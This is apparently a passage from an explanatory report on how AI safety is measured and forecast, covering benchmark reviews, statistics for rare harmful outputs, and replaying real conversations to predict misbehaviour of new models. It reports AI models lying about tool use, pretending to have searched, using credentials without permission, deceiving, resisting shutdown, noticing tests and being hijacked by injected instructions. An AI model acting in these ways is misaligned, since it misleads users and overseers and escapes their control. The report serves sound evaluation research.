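Most safety tests are much simpler than these scenes. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 143 (68%) use isolated exchanges, in which the model gets one message and gives one reply. Such a test can show whether a model will write an insulting joke, but not whether an agent with a job and several hours will quietly work around a restriction. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks the designers had defined in advance, 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

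They propose weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In the paper's example, an older Claude model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. The failure rates, 2.2% and 15.2%, differ by a factor of about seven. But self-harm made up 0.05% of real requests in the paper's data and sexual content 5.93%, so the estimated failures are about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 110 of all real requests, a factor of roughly 800. The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula. These frequencies don't measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds about sexual content. The formula also assumes that the model refuses as often in real use as in the test, which may be false if the model suspects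 it is being tested.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of the more alarming behaviours, including deception, self-preservation and copying oneself to other computers. Three of them separately rated each study on whether it measures the property it names, whether it covers the whole property, and whether the findings would hold outside the experiment. They used the majority rating for each question and classed a study's evidence as "speculative" if any of these ratings was "insufficient". No study scored high on the third question. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not how likely the event is.

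Strategic deception had the broadest support, but Uuk and colleagues couldn't tell whether models were pursuing a goal or matching a pattern that the prompt suggested. The same doubt applies to the blackmail scene. They judged situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring could have reversed that verdict. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and its verdict now looks out of date on whether models can recognise tests. It could still be right about other kinds of self-knowledge, where a model may only be repeating facts about itself from its training data.

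Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous behaviours, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test with high external validity, because it would have to put real people at risk. Evaluation awareness makes this worse, since any safe imitation contains cues that the model could notice. Building the imitation from real material partly addresses the problem. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* does this with past conversations between users and an earlier model.

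## Forecasting rare behaviour in deployment from small tests

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 queries. A tester who runs 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If users send ten million queries, about 100 of those queries will produce dangerous advice.

A test that finds no cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent queries is (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 queries and a rate of 0.3%, that chance is still 5%, so a tester who sees no cases can only rule out rates above about 0.3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 queries with no cases, and showing that it is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million.

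### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Testers often take one answer per question. But a model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 500 times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

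With this many answers, even rare grading mistakes matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests a lower error rate, only about one false alarm in 50,000 answers even if every flagged answer was harmless. False alarms therefore probably don't explain Llama's 74%, unless the grader is less accurate on Llama's answers.

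Angell and colleagues cut the cost with a method called importance sampling. They push the model's internal activity in an unsafe direction, which makes harmful answers common, and then give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the real model / probability under the altered model

Suppose 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, and each of those counts as 1/2,000 of a case. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is (100 / 2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would have had about a 5% chance of finding even one. In the paper's tests, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

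The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. An exact figure for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when a million people phrase the request differently.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record by studying how the highest floods are distributed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, at Anthropic. They first estimate the chance p that each test query produces the behaviour, then convert it to a score that rises with p:

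score = −ln(−ln(p))

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, those shares range from 1% for the tenth-highest score to 0.1% for the highest. Extending the line to 0.001% gives a forecast of the score of the riskiest query in 100,000.

A straight line here means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln(p) by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 100,000. The factor is then 5/6, and the forecast continues like this:

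| Number of queries | Chance for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | forecast |
| 10 million | 1 in 260 | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few values it starts from. If the second measurement had been 2 in 100,000, the forecast in the last row would be 1 in 59, more than four times as high. Using ten values instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a weakness.

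Their main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries per substance. The team used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, most experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000.

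The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. It underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

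The method also did fairly well in more realistic conditions. When the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to a job, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

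These forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 is in a dialect in which the model's safety training fails completely. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one. If it doesn't, the scores won't reflect the problem and the fitted line will miss it, just as a fit to small models can miss a kind of failure that only dominates in large ones. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running that many.

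Another method estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, search near them for prompts that produce even more extreme responses, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. Four stages with a probability of 10% each would reach a 1-in-10,000 event. The method needs only the model's replies, as few as 200. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and so far the researchers have measured only overlong and repetitive answers. They warn that the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour.

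### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids artificial prompts by testing new models on past user conversations. It introduced this method in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and tested it at scale in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. OpenAI removes identifying details from a conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the model's real conversations, so OpenAI can compare its forecast with the model's actual behaviour.

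The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

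The first row is impressive, because OpenAI correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. The forecast in the last row, for calculator hacking, was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI blames most of its largest errors on differences between its simulation software and the software that serves real users. It estimates that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

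Across three releases, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, and reusing the previous model's rates gives 0.87. OpenAI's own planned comparison also found no overall advantage over assuming that rates would stay the same, with the forecasts closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours.

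The simulation is more useful for spotting large changes. Rates of forbidden content changed by at least half in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts from past conversations, got 7 right. A developer deciding whether to release a model probably cares more about these changes than about the average error. OpenAI registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but it later improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts before looking at the results. It also corrected mistakes in the comparison figures after seeing the results, so these predictions are weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance and left unchanged.

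Models could barely tell the simulation from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those in every group of traditional tests.

### Forecasts since June 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the model's release, predicted about as much forbidden content overall as from GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. Either change could be chance, because the statistical test would flag about one in ten categories that hadn't changed. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, and the rates in the replay were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. This suggests that OpenAI has fixed much of the software problem, though it doesn't test forecasts for a new model. OpenAI couldn't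 fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents. A second model simulated the tools' responses, so the agents could not damage a live system. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret credential without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag in the most severe category, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of 3, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

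These replays were easier to recognise as tests than the chats were. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, although those came from a mix of models. Leaving out tasks where either model voiced suspicion didn't shrink Astra's advantage. That is reassuring, but it only covers suspicions the models included in their written reasoning.

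### Public data and a public science

Outsiders can't check most of this work because users' conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. For OpenAI's models, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. But for the six behaviours most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work that people now give to agents.

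Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from four developers by how often a judge found something wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Everyday chats may reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or both rankings may just reflect the models' general quality, a doubt that also applies to safety benchmarks whose scores rise with capability.

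A 2026 proposal for a public science of model behaviour would make such comparisons routine. Researchers would share simulated situations, written definitions of each behaviour and automated judges, and rerun the tests as new models appear. They would publish the full transcripts so that others could notice behaviours the first team hadn't looked for, challenge the judges' decisions or add situations from their own field. A nurse, for example, might see that a simulated patient never describes symptoms the way real patients do.

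The proposal calls for realistic tests, which estimate what a model will do in current use, and wide-ranging tests, which vary the situation to find out what causes the behaviour. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of replayed chats. If varying one detail at a time shows that it does so mainly when people share their own writing, a developer can expect more flattery in a new app for novelists, even without past conversations from that app.

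A public collection would risk contamination, so it would need a steady supply of new situations. It would also have to keep old versions of its judges to avoid the problem OpenAI had with its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

### When users, tools or models change

People use a more capable model for new things, so replaying old conversations misses those uses. OpenAI's sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who hasn't allowed the use of their data. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations could be riskier than those in the sample.

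Long agent tasks are harder to replay than chats. In ordinary chats, simulating only the next reply worked about as well as simulating several. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and an early choice can lead it into situations that the earlier model never reached. The simulator has to generate more material as the agent's path moves further from the original.

Calculations that assume random queries don't hold for deliberate misuse, because someone who finds a wording that works once in 10,000 attempts can send it thousands of times. According to OpenAI, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack an agent through instructions placed in a web page or file, up from an earlier 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would now need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, up from 18. That is a big improvement, but a computer can easily make 330 attempts, and real attackers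 learn from their failures. Developers should therefore also report how often a model resists a determined attacker who has a stated number of attempts, as OpenAI does in another test.

Behaviour also changes after release, because companies revise a model's instructions and safeguards, and users change what they ask. OpenAI found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model to the next. Forecasters therefore need to state which period and version a forecast covers, and keep checking it.

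Monitoring for known problems won't catch new ones. OpenAI has used AI judges to search past conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its published rules for model behaviour. This method narrows the search but is badly suited to finding failures that please the user, such as flattery or a confident false answer.
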